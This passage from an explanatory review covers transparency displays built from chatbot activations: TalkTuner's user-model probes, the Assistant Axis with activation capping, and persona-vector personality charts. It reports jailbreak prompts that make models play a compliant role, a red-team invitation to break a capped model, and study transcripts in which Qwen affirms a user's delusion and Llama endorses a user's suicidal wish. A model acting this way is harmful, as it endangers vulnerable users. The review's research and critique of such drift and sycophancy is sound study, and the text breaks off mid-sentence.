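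Over all turns, including early ones when the panel had little information, accuracy was 70.4 per cent for men and 58.6 per cent for women. Accuracy improved for men as they kept chatting but barely changed for women. Six of the women had chats of more than four turns, and the panel was wrong about three of them, switching each to male. One had asked for camping ideas, another had mentioned enjoying outdoor activities, and the third had written that she didn't own any dresses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gap could be due to chance with so few people, but the individual errors look like stereotyping.

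### Wrong about the person, right about the model

One of the men noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses for the party. He had given no information about his gender, and the panel showed "female".

The reading was wrong about him but right about how the chatbot was treating him, which explained the dresses. Chen and colleagues saw this several times. The 78 per cent figure is therefore the wrong measure of a transparency display. A panel that copied the user's details from a registration form would score 100 per cent, but it would not have shown this man how the chatbot was treating him.

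A better test compares the reading with the model's behaviour. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, 2025) reports such a test on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. The team trained a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, instead of using simple probes. They took real conversations from people who had stated their gender in a survey, and added a request for a made-up Wikipedia summary or obituary of the user. The gender in the resulting text showed what the model had assumed. The decoder's answer matched the person's stated gender 61 per cent of the time and the model's assumption 73 per cent.

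The decoder therefore predicted the model's assumptions about the user more accurately than the user's actual attributes, as a display should. It was still wrong about the model's assumptions in more than a quarter of cases. Establishing what the model assumed was itself difficult. When asked to write a story about the user, Llama almost always made the main character a woman, whoever the user was, and Choi and colleagues could not find requests without a similar bias for attributes other than gender.

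So when the panel is wrong about a user, the user has to look at the answers to find out whether the chatbot or the probe made the error. The dresses showed the man at the party that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. When the panel labelled a woman male after she asked about camping, either the chatbot was treating her as a man or the probe was wrong, and camping advice may look much the same in both cases.

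### What people did with the controls

Nearly half of the participants found biased responses, mostly by comparing answers before and after changing a setting. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives. When he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot planned eight days for the same request. The researchers had not anticipated this kind of bias. Another participant got much shorter answers after changing the education or status setting. Three reported longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

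A user can't tell from a "low income" reading alone that an answer about flights is false. The controls partly make up for this, because a user who changes the setting sees both answers.

This comparison is informal, though. A chatbot may word its answer differently each time even without intervention, and pushing the model along the "low status" direction may change other things too. Chen and colleagues admit that they treated the four attributes as independent. The eight-day itinerary is only one answer, but it is a good reason to run a proper test with many repetitions.

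Users could make a similar comparison without access to activations by opening two chats and giving a different gender in each. Five participants mentioned writing their details into the prompt, but preferred clicking. The study didn't test whether people would find as many biases by typing. Typing also tests how the chatbot treats people who state their gender, which is slightly different from changing an assumption that nobody has stated, as the controls do.

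Participants did not want to abolish every stereotype. The man who was offered dresses would have been happy with conventional men's clothes.

### Why trust rose for some and fell for others

Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the panel was right about them. One said they trusted the chatbot more when the reading was correct, because it had "a correct opinion on me and what I'm looking for".

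This is understandable for clothes but is generally a mistake. Correctly inferring someone's gender is no evidence that the chatbot has the flight times right, and it can even make the answers worse. One woman found that she got better advice after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile". Her trust fell once she saw what the chatbot did with an accurate model of her. Another woman wanted to know why it had not recommended hiking when it took her for a woman.

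Participants who saw only the panel were therefore responding to whether the chatbot had identified them correctly, while those who used the controls were also responding to how it treated other people. How it treats other people is the better guide to how much to rely on the chatbot, because it concerns the answers.

The researchers also measured how much participants liked the system. On seven-point scales, participants rated their desire to see the user model in future at 6.11 on average, and their desire for the controls at 6.00. They were also significantly more willing to use the full version again than the plain chat window. The researchers describe shuffling the tasks but not the order of the interfaces, so novelty and practice may account for some of that difference.

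### Discomfort and privacy

Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them, and the discomfort was often worse when an inference was wrong. The man labelled female thought that someone whose friends already mocked him for seeming feminine would be hurt if a chatbot labelled him female too. One woman was a little offended at "how it feels to not be understood". Correcting an error can also be unpleasant. One participant gave the example of a poor user who has to click on "low" to get suitable advice.

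Seven participants worried about privacy, three of them specifically about advertising. But the model makes these inferences whether or not anyone displays them. One participant said that if the user model was always there, she would rather see it and be able to adjust it. Another pointed out that without the panel, nobody would know how much the chatbot had inferred about users.

The reply is right about who already holds the information, and hiding the panel wouldn't protect people from being profiled in other ways. Garg recovered the same four attributes from word counts in the transcript alone, so a company that stores conversations can profile the people in them without a probe. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) used the Harvard group's wording to have models infer people's gender, age and socioeconomic status from just a social media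 handle.

But a display exposes users in some new ways. Anyone looking over the user's shoulder can read "lower class" at a glance instead of having to work it out from the conversation. The operator can also learn from corrections. If a user sets her gender to female, the company has her own statement that she is a woman, where before it had only a guess. Chen and colleagues argue that their method is better for privacy than typing personal details into a chat, because the setting never enters the transcript, but that holds only if the operator doesn't record the settings.

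Participants' worry about advertising concerns what companies do with inferences, which a display cannot control. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, quotes an example from Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, in which a car dealer's chatbot forms a confident estimate of how much a customer is willing to spend. Zittrain suggests that people could ask or require operators to share what their models infer about users and let users correct it. Seeing the estimate would help the car buyer mainly as a warning to shop elsewhere. If the estimate were too low, correcting it would work against the buyer, and the dealer has a strong reason not to show it at all.

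### What the study did not measure

The study recorded what participants thought of TalkTuner, which biases they noticed and how often its readings were right. It did not measure whether TalkTuner helped anyone make better decisions, such as catching a false claim that users of the plain window missed. Each person took part in a single session on low-stakes tasks, so it is also unknown whether they became more careful with other chatbots or would still look at the panel after a month.

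The study also did not measure harm. Its 19 participants were highly educated, and most had a background in science or technology, so they were probably quicker than average to experiment with settings. The study did not include the people most likely to get a worse answer because a chatbot infers they are poor or uneducated.

### Reading and correcting user models in newer systems

Since then, most progress has been in finding out what shapes a user model and how well researchers can change it. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) criticised the TalkTuner conversations because the invented users revealed who they were largely through stereotypes, which made it impossible to isolate the effect of those stereotypes. They instead wrote 14,000 conversations from templates. In some, the user stated an age, gender, race or social class. In others, the user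 only asked about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a group.

Stereotyped topics were often enough for the model to infer a user's demographic group. When users of Google's Gemma 2 asked about things associated with Asian people, the probe read "Asian" in 98.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 7.4 per cent when the topics were neutral. On Llama 3.1 the figures were 24.6 per cent and zero. Yet when users asked directly what the models thought their demographics were, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2 per cent of the time, so asking would have revealed almost nothing. Stating the facts helped but did not always prevent errors. Even after users had given their gender, topics associated with another gender led the probe on Llama to the wrong one in up to 38.6 per cent of conversations.

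Writing style also affects a model's answers, perhaps more than an explicit clue such as a name does. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared messages in styles associated with women and men, and signed some of them with a woman's or a man's name. Probes identified the style with an accuracy above 0.97 and the gender of the name with an accuracy of at most 0.72. Only the style changed the model's answers. A panel that showed only "gender: female" would not tell a user whether the style or the name had changed the answer.

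It is less certain whether such probes work on natural conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on messages in which users state their attributes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.99 on similar messages sent to Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.70 on them. Part of the difficulty may be that ordinary chats contain little information about the user. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large and recent model, to infer users' demographics from their conversations. Except on gender and English proficiency, it did no better than always naming the most common group. Probes on smaller models beat that baseline, but only in some of the later layers.

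Control has improved more clearly. Holmov and colleagues compress the activations into 128 numbers that can reproduce the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and then change those numbers. On Llama, this altered the answers about the chosen attribute 78 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for steering the ordinary activations and 13 per cent for a random change. The gains on two other models were smaller. Altering the user's apparent intentions could also change whether a model refused a request, so a company would have reason to limit which settings users can adjust.

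The same experiment shows a side effect that TalkTuner had assumed would not occur. When the researchers changed one attribute, the answers about the other twelve also changed 37 per cent of the time on average. Someone who corrects their gender on such a panel might unknowingly change what the model infers about their education, so the panel would need to update the other readings after each change.

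Correcting the model's inference works best when the user specifies an identity. Neplenbroek and colleagues used probe weights, much as TalkTuner does, to steer models back towards the identity a user had stated, and by the end of the conversation the models favoured that group in more than 77 per cent of cases. Steering towards "no information" was much less successful, and when the user's background was relevant to a question, the answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. A user who wants the chatbot to assume nothing about their race could not yet rely on a button to achieve this.

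## The Assistant Axis: an internal measure of a chatbot slipping out of its usual character

Viégas and Wattenberg wanted a gauge for the role the chatbot itself is playing, in addition to a display of the user model such as TalkTuner's. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) describes a measurement that could drive such a gauge. Several of the team worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

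A language model learns from text about many kinds of characters, so it can write as a pirate or as a tax adviser. Companies then train it to play one character, a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues looked for a number that measures how close a model is to that character at a given moment. A drop in that number during a conversation would indicate persona drift, a gradual shift away from the assistant character.

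### Finding the direction

The researchers used three openly released models: Gemma 2 27B from Google, Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. With another model's help, they wrote 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and five instructions for playing each one. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction. One question was how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. A blunt character would answer it differently from a tactful one.

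A language model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded those that were not. Averaging the activations over the remaining answers gave a vector for each role. For the assistant, they did the same with answers that the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

v = average activation as the assistant − average of the role vectors.

The second average includes only roles that the model played fully, without mentioning that it was an AI.

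Subtracting one average from another always produces a direction, whether or not it means anything, so the researchers checked the axis by computing the direction along which the role vectors alone varied most. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators were towards one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits were towards the other. The roles' positions were similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair. The ordinary assistant, which was not used in the calculation, fell within 3 per cent of the consultants' end of the scale. The Assistant Axis pointed much the same way as this direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was above 0.71 in each model's middle layer.

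Changing the activations gave better evidence that the direction affects what the models say. When researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes tended to make the models write in a mystical, theatrical style, whatever the question.

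### Which conversations moved the models

Lu and colleagues track a conversation by averaging the activations over all the tokens of each reply and projecting the average onto the axis. This gives one number per turn. A high number means the model is close to its usual assistant character.

Three other language models played the users, in conversations of up to 15 turns on four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Each simulated user had an invented background; one was a graduate student who struggled with perfectionism and wrote late at night when her therapist wasn't available. Each of the three held 100 conversations per subject with every model tested.

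The models mostly stayed in the assistant's normal range during coding and writing conversations. All three models moved much further from it when users talked through emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness, and this happened with all three simulated users. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users had asked for particular creative voices. Llama moved most in the philosophical conversations.

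In an analysis of single messages, requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. The models moved away from that end after users confided something painful, asked what being a model feels like, or accused the model of hiding behind its training.

The user's latest message seems to matter more than how far the model had already moved. Lu and colleagues could use the wording of that message alone to account for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The two influences are hard to separate because the message is itself a product of the conversation so far. If Bing worked similarly, Roose's question about a rake probably did bring the search assistant back briefly, before it slipped out of character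 again and declared its love.

The same finding weakens the case for a gauge, because someone could predict more than half of the variation in its readings from the user's messages alone. Garg's word counts raised a similar doubt about TalkTuner's probes.

Lu and colleagues had people check the transcripts but acknowledge that simulated users probably don't behave entirely like real ones. They may also have exaggerated the drift by telling the simulated users that the purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior". Simulated users who asked about code received the same instruction, so the comparison between topics is reasonably fair. How often models drift with ordinary people is still unknown.

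### Distance from the assistant and harmful replies

The researchers tested whether a model's safety depends on the character it is playing, since drift would matter little if it didn't. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening exchanges. They followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time, such as asking for ransomware strategies, and counted how often the model gave a harmful reply.

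The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often harmful replies followed. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation between openings in how often this happened. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies, while those far from it sometimes did, depending on the role they were playing. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon was more harmful.

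The reading is therefore somewhat useful as a warning. But a model playing a demon also writes like one in its first reply, so a classifier that reads the reply would probably tell demons from angels better than the axis does. Lu and colleagues did not compare the two.

A normal reading can also falsely reassure a user watching the gauge that the problem is over. In one test, the user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the reading started far from the assistant end. After several ordinary questions about how to research investments, the reading returned to the normal range. The user then asked about obtaining a fake passport. In repeated runs of this step, Qwen refused only half the time, which was still an improvement because it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

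### A conversation that reinforced a delusion

The paper also follows several longer conversations in which a person or another language model played the user. In one, the user came to believe they were awakening Qwen and uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness.

At first, Qwen wrote that it was not aware in the way the user was, but also that it was not merely matching patterns. The user insisted that something else was happening, and the projection onto the Assistant Axis fell as the exchange went on.

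When the user then mentioned that their family was worried, the reading was already far from the assistant end, and Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." The reading stayed low when the user brought up the family's concern again, and Qwen called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind.

An outsider could have recognised the later replies as dangerous without any measurement. The earlier decline matters more because a warning then could have come in time. But Qwen's text was also changing from cautious to encouraging during that decline, and the paper does not test whether an attentive reader would have noticed just as early. Each reading is an average over a finished reply, so in this form it can be used to warn about the next message but not the one it measures.

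Other conversations went wrong in similar ways. One simulated user confided in Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be with them forever and missed what may have been an allusion to suicide. In another conversation, a user became attached to Llama and eventually said they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. Llama's reading on the Assistant Axis had declined slowly over the conversation.

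### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by setting a minimum for the projection. They call this activation capping, although the limit is really a floor. At each chosen layer, the software changes the activation h to

h_new = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of one, and τ is the floor. If the projection h · v is already above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the software adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ.

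Suppose the axis is v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation is h = (2, 1) and the floor is 3. The projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is 1 below the floor. The software therefore adds 1 × v, giving (2.6, 1.8), whose projection is 3. The part of the activation at right angles to the axis, (0.8, −0.6), does not change, so information unrelated to the assistant character should be preserved.

The researchers tried many combinations of layers and floors on Qwen and Llama. The best floor was close to the average projection of ordinary assistant replies. They applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later half of each network.

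The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These told the model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent according to the paper, or roughly 50 per cent according to Anthropic's own post about the work. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 88 per cent of the time, so even a 60 per cent reduction would leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working.

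Capping had little effect on scores in four tests, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved the scores slightly. But Lu and colleagues chose their settings using these tests and the jailbreaks, so the results may make capping look somewhat better than it is.

The researchers then replayed the harmful conversations with capping switched on. Qwen's replies no longer encouraged the delusion, but instead nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. Llama's replies treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress. The user's messages were identical in both versions, so the replies are easy to compare, but the test doesn't show how a person would have reacted to the better ones. A user who wanted to hear that the model was awake might have argued harder or switched to another chatbot.

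### Showing the state or correcting it

Once a provider can read this state, it can also correct it, so showing the state to the user needs some further justification.

For the worst conversations, correction has clear advantages because it acts before the reply reaches the user and requires nothing from them. The people these simulated users represent would also struggle to use a gauge. Someone who believed they were awakening Qwen might take a needle moving away from "assistant" as proof that they were succeeding. Someone who regarded Llama as their only companion might be pleased that it had left its professional role. Even a user who understood the warning could do little except change the subject or leave.

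But if capping lets a harmful reply through, nothing on the screen distinguishes it from a reply the system handled properly. A display would at least give a sceptical user, or a relative looking at the conversation, a reason to be careful.

Users also often want a chatbot to leave its assistant character. A novelist who asks for a villain's monologue, for example, wants it in the villain's voice. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant character, and none of the four ability tests measured fiction or role-play. Capping may therefore make a chatbot worse at creative work without lowering its scores on those tests. A display would let writers see the change and decide whether it was a problem.

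A company could use the same technique to hold its chatbot to any character it liked, including one that is good at selling things, and users could not easily detect this from the text. This is another argument for publishing the readings, because outsiders could check them, provided the company reported them honestly.

Providers could do both, but correcting the state can make the reading useless. In the capped layers, the projection cannot fall below the floor, so a gauge reading those layers would look normal however badly the conversation was going. Lu and colleagues avoid this by taking their readings from the middle layer and capping later ones. Another option is to display how much the software adds to keep the projection at the floor. A large correction would mean that the conversation kept pushing the model out of character, even if the replies looked fine.

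For self-harm and delusions, it is probably better to correct the chatbot first and use a display as a backup, because the user is the person least able to act on what it shows. Displays make more sense for role-play and outside checks. These judgments are based on simulated conversations, since Lu and colleagues tested neither approach on real users. Researchers have tested displays of several personality traits on people, which is better evidence about whether users can understand such readings.

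### The demonstration on Neuronpedia

Anyone can try both approaches at once on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for inspecting and changing the insides of AI models. Its *Assistant Axis* (2026) shows an ordinary and a capped version of Llama 3.3 70B side by side, with a scale from "Role-Play" to "Assistant" that tracks each version's position during the conversation. Visitors can open prepared conversations about isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud, or write their own messages.

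This is a working transparency display for the system model, and the comparison makes it more informative than a gauge alone. Unlike ordinary chatbot users, visitors can see what the low reading corresponds to in the text and what the capped model would have written instead.

The demonstration is aimed at people interested in research, and it carries a warning because the isolation example refers to self-harm. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, a Neuronpedia blog post announcing the demonstration, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) invited readers to try to make the capped model misbehave, cautioning that it was "not unbreakable". Such attempts are useful for finding weaknesses, but people trying to break a model are a poor guide to how a distressed user would read the scale.

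### What one axis leaves out

The axis measures how far a chatbot has moved from its usual character, but that character can also cause harm, for example by being sycophantic. The traits closest to Llama's ordinary assistant include "supportive" and "generous", which would also describe a chatbot that tells people they were right to lie to their partner. A flattering reply could therefore come with a normal reading. Lu and colleagues found sycophancy in the drifting conversations but did not test whether the axis detects it in ordinary conversations.

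Much of what happens in a model also lies outside the space of characters. In ordinary chats, the directions that distinguish the roles together explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues expect that some aspects of the assistant do not follow a straight direction. The three models they studied were also much less capable than the best systems of the time, and none used step-by-step reasoning before answering.

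The axis seems to be reproducible. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it for Qwen in English with just 30 roles and 50 questions. Their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original.

They then translated the roles and questions into 30 other languages and repeated the process. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Two separate attempts in Swahili agreed with each other at 0.886, so random variation probably does not explain the low Swahili figure. Translation errors might explain some of it, because a language model translated the text and nobody checked the translations.

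Measured on the English axis, Qwen's ordinary state fell below the English floor in all 30 other languages, which would be a serious problem for a display. A gauge calibrated in English could show a Swahili speaker that the chatbot was out of character before anything had gone wrong, and a cap calibrated in English would keep altering its replies.

The mismatch mattered less when the researchers used the axis to influence behaviour. In nine languages, they combined a jailbreak with harmful requests and pushed Qwen towards or away from the assistant. A strong push towards the assistant reduced the share of replies that gave harmful help from 51 to 23 per cent. Pushing away along a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than using the English axis. An English axis may therefore work well enough for steering in other languages, even though its thresholds are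 wrong for them.

Some behaviours may have no usable direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) looked for one that corresponds to giving in when a user pushes back. Promising candidates failed stricter checks in both models, while a control direction passed. The models were far smaller than those with an Assistant Axis, so the result does not count against the axis. But designers could not assume that the same method would produce a gauge for giving in.

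Other researchers have begun to adapt the method. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a similar floor to keep a model describing a concept in plain English when it would otherwise start acting it out. Lu and colleagues describe making capping practical for deployed systems as an open problem, and Anthropic does not claim in its post that Claude uses capping.

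## Personality charts drawn from the model's activations

The Assistant Axis gives a single number, which may not reveal sycophancy. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab measured several traits separately, including sycophancy, and showed the results in a circular chart beside the conversation. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested the chart on people designing a chatbot for emotional support. In May 2026, Karny and colleagues published a larger experiment in which people judged a chatbot's traits before and after talking to it.

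In the larger experiment, people with a chart described the chatbot more accurately than people without one. The value of this result depends on what the researchers counted as accurate, and therefore on how they calculated the scores.

### Building a persona vector

Both studies built their persona vectors with a method other researchers had published earlier in 2025. For empathy, a Claude model wrote five pairs of system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a user types anything. Each pair contained one instruction to respond with compassion and genuine care and another to stay detached and focus on facts. Claude also wrote 40 questions meant to bring out the trait, such as how the chatbot would support a close friend who had just lost their job.

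A small Llama model then answered every question under every prompt, giving 10 × 40 = 400 replies per trait. Models don't always follow their instructions, so OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rated each reply from 0 to 100 for empathy. The researchers kept only the replies to compassionate prompts that scored in the upper half of the scale and the replies to detached prompts that scored in the lower half.

They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each remaining reply, then subtracted the detached average from the empathetic one to get the persona vector. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for empathetic replies and (1, 0) for detached ones, the persona vector would be (2, 1).

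This method needs much less data than TalkTuner's probes did, and it doesn't require training a classifier. Karny and colleagues concede that more complex methods might capture the traits more faithfully.

The method worked less well for unpleasant traits. Llama often refused to be toxic, which left fewer usable replies, and the judge misclassified some of the subtler replies. So for toxicity and sycophancy, the researchers generated five times as many replies in the second study and switched to a stronger judge, GPT-4.1.

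A more basic limitation is that every sycophantic reply came from a model instructed to be sycophantic. The activations of a chatbot that flatters people because of its training might look different.

### Turning a score into a percentage

The software scores a chatbot by projecting one activation onto each persona vector. The first study used the activation at the end of the system prompt, so the chart predicted the chatbot's personality before anyone had talked to it. The second study used the activation at the end of the user's latest message, which meant the chart could update before the reply appeared.

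Raw scores have different ranges for different traits, so the researchers looked for the extremes of each. In the second study, they gave Llama system prompts that asked for as much of a trait, or of its opposite, as possible. They then simulated conversations of 12 turns in which each message tried to bring out a different trait or its opposite, repeated this in ten random orders, and recorded the highest and lowest scores. For a positive score, the chart shows

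percentage = 100 × score / highest observed score.

The software divides positive scores by the highest observed score, so if that was 0.8, a raw score of 0.4 appears as 50 per cent. It divides negative scores by the lowest observed score and puts the result under the opposite label. If the lowest empathy score was −0.4, a raw score of −0.1 appears as 25 per cent "unempathetic" and 0 per cent "empathetic". Scores beyond the observed extremes appear as 100 per cent, so the chart cannot show a chatbot getting any worse after that point.

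"50 per cent empathetic" therefore means halfway to the most empathetic state the researchers produced. If they had found a state with a score of 1.6, the same chatbot would have been shown as 25 per cent empathetic. A company could make its chatbot look less sycophantic by using a more sycophantic state as the top of its scale, without falsifying any measurements. Karny and colleagues warn more generally that a provider could lower the displayed sycophancy to make its product look safer.

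The scores also depended on things unrelated to personality. In the first study, short system prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and only complete, properly punctuated sentences gave stable scores. To account for this, the researchers used prompts of different lengths to find the extremes and required participants to write grammatically. A participant's percentages could still depend partly on how much they had written.

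### The chart, the trajectory panel and the alerts

The chart is a sunburst, with wedges arranged in rings around a centre. The inner ring groups the traits into desirable (green), potentially harmful (red) and neutral (grey). In the outer ring, each trait and its opposite have separate wedges, and a longer wedge means a higher percentage. A spiky outline suggests an extreme personality, and a smooth one a balanced personality. Users can hover over a wedge to see the trait's definition, exact percentage and opposite.

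In the second study, some participants also had a panel below the chart that plotted one trait over the conversation. Each turn was a dot between the trait's two poles, joined by a line to the dot before it. Clicking on a dot brought back the chart for that turn and scrolled to its message. A user who noticed a jump in "romantic" could use this to find the message just before it.

After each turn, the software also identified the trait that had changed most since the previous turn. It posted a notice in the chat with the words "Behavioral Swing" and the trait's name, and made the relevant message, dot and wedge pulse.

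The alerts work well for drawing attention to sudden changes, but they could miss a trait that rises slightly on every turn while others move up and down. Llama drifted slowly in this way in the conversation about leaving the world behind. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts compare only the two most recent turns and suggest tracking changes over the whole conversation.

### Designing a chatbot for emotional support

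The first study had 80 participants, 42 with the chart and 38 without. Each wrote a system prompt for a companion that would support someone through difficult times, then predicted how the chatbot would score on eight scales: empathy, sociality, encouragement, humour, formality, sycophancy, hallucination (making things up) and toxicity. The group with the chart saw it only after making these predictions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and could go back to change the prompt.

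For the analysis, the researchers split each scale into two labels, such as "honest" and "sycophantic". They excluded "toxic" because none of the chatbots scored above zero on it. Participants misjudged eleven of the remaining fifteen labels. They mostly expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest, truthful, funny and casual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious.

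The count of eleven misjudged labels out of fifteen overstates how wrong participants were. Someone who overestimates a chatbot's honesty will tend to underestimate its sycophancy, since these are two ends of the same scale, and the total counts three such errors twice. Participants' predictions also rose and fell with the scores on all fifteen labels, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. They had a fair idea of which prompts would produce a warmer chatbot, but they could not have known that 100 per cent meant the most extreme score from a set of prompts written by Claude. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their coarse rating scale may also have exaggerated the errors.

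Some of the scores were also poor measures of the trait. To check them, the researchers had Claude write system prompts that expressed each trait at one of five levels, and calculated how well the scores followed those levels. They used R², the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line fit to the requested level explains. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for five of the traits, but only 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. Users could not tell from the chart that the hallucination score was less reliable than the others.

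One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot wasn't prioritising them, and then received false information from it. The chart may have given a real warning, but the measure is so weak that the match may have been luck.

The chart made no detectable difference to what people built. Participants wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their prompt with the chart and 1.58 without it, and the finished chatbots had similar scores on every trait. The two groups were about equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet people who had the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05.

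At the end, the chart group also trusted their chatbots more, at 5.60 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.13 in the other group. Karny and colleagues' conclusion that the chart increased trust is doubtful, because the chart group's trust did not rise significantly more than the other group's. The chart group had also reported slightly more trust before seeing a chart, though that gap could easily be chance.

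The researchers suggest that the task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since most reasonable prompts produce an acceptable emotional-support chatbot. They also think people may need several sessions to learn to use the chart, or reminders to stop and think about it. A more informative test would have people build a chatbot for which one particular trait is dangerous and check whether the chart helps them avoid that trait.

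### Judging a chatbot before and after a conversation

Participants in the first study made their predictions before seeing the chart, so the study did not measure whether seeing it helped them judge their chatbot more accurately. Karny and colleagues designed the second study to test this. They used a larger Llama model, because smaller ones behaved inconsistently in conversation, and reduced the scales to six: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romance, sophistication and how robotic the chatbot seemed.

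Each of the 246 participants completed two sessions, in which they read a system prompt, rated the chatbot they expected on six traits, chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it again. One session used a formal, compliant assistant and the other used a bold character willing to play any role. Half the participants met the bold character first.

Participants saw no chart in the first session, which served as a baseline. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups for the second session. The 81 people in the control group saw only a list of trait definitions. Another 85 saw a fixed chart calculated from the system prompt, and the other 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, along with the panel and alerts.

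Participants gave ratings from −10 to +10, which the researchers converted to a scale from −1 to 1 and compared with the scores from the activations. Each person's error was

error = √[ (1/6) × the sum of (rating − score)² over the six traits ].

Because of the squaring, one large miss adds more to the error than several small ones.

Without a chart, participants judged the chatbot's traits poorly. In the first session, their average error was around 0.6 to 0.7, and they correctly identified the direction of a trait, such as toxic or respectful, only about 52 per cent of the time. Talking to the chatbot seemed to make their judgements less accurate. Measured against the same starting scores, their average error rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.63 after it for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-play character.

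In the second session, people with either kind of chart made smaller errors than those without one. The researchers report the differences as d, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. A negative d means that errors were smaller with a chart.

| When participants gave the rating | Score used for comparison | Effect of any chart (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Start of conversation | −0.49 |
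| After the chat | Start of conversation | −0.34 |
| After the chat | Last turn | −0.35 |
| After the chat | Average over conversation | −0.36 |

These effects are modest. If errors followed a bell curve, a d of −0.36 would mean that about 64 per cent of people with a chart did better than the average person without one.

The updating chart did better than the fixed one only on the last comparison in the table (d = −0.32). Karny and colleagues argue that this comparison fits the task best because participants rated the chatbot's behaviour over the whole conversation. Their argument is reasonable, and the result became slightly stronger when they adjusted for each person's accuracy in the first session. But they had not preregistered their analysis plan, and a p-value of 0.037 on one comparison out of four is fairly weak evidence.

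The charts helped mainly with the role-play chatbot. The researchers attribute this to its less predictable behaviour, which would make a chart more useful. In their simulations, however, a single message changed the role-play chatbot's scores by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.23 for the assistant. That difference seems too small to explain much. The role-play prompt was also vaguer, so people without a chart may have had less information to work from.

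The control group became more confident in predicting the chatbot but no more accurate, while neither chart group's confidence rose significantly. Karny and colleagues suggest that seeing the chart helped people recognise the limits of their judgment. This is plausible, but a significant rise in one group and not in another doesn't establish that the groups differed, and the first study found no difference in how confidence changed.

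People with the updating chart said they checked it more often than people with the fixed chart did, but they rated it less clear (0.60 against 1.15, on a scale from −3 to 3). A fixed chart may be enough for many chatbots. It would resemble the "nutritional label" that Karny and colleagues proposed in the first study as a standard disclosure.

### Marking people against the chart's own scores

The study marked people's answers against the same scores that the chart displayed, which weakens this result. Suppose researchers tested whether a bathroom scale helps people estimate their weight, and marked the estimates using the same scale. If the scale read five kilograms too heavy, people who looked at it would get better marks but have a worse idea of their weight.

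One participant, P224, gave a chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, +1, while its average score was −0.38. The difference is 1.38. Even if P224 had matched the scores for the other five traits exactly, the error would have been

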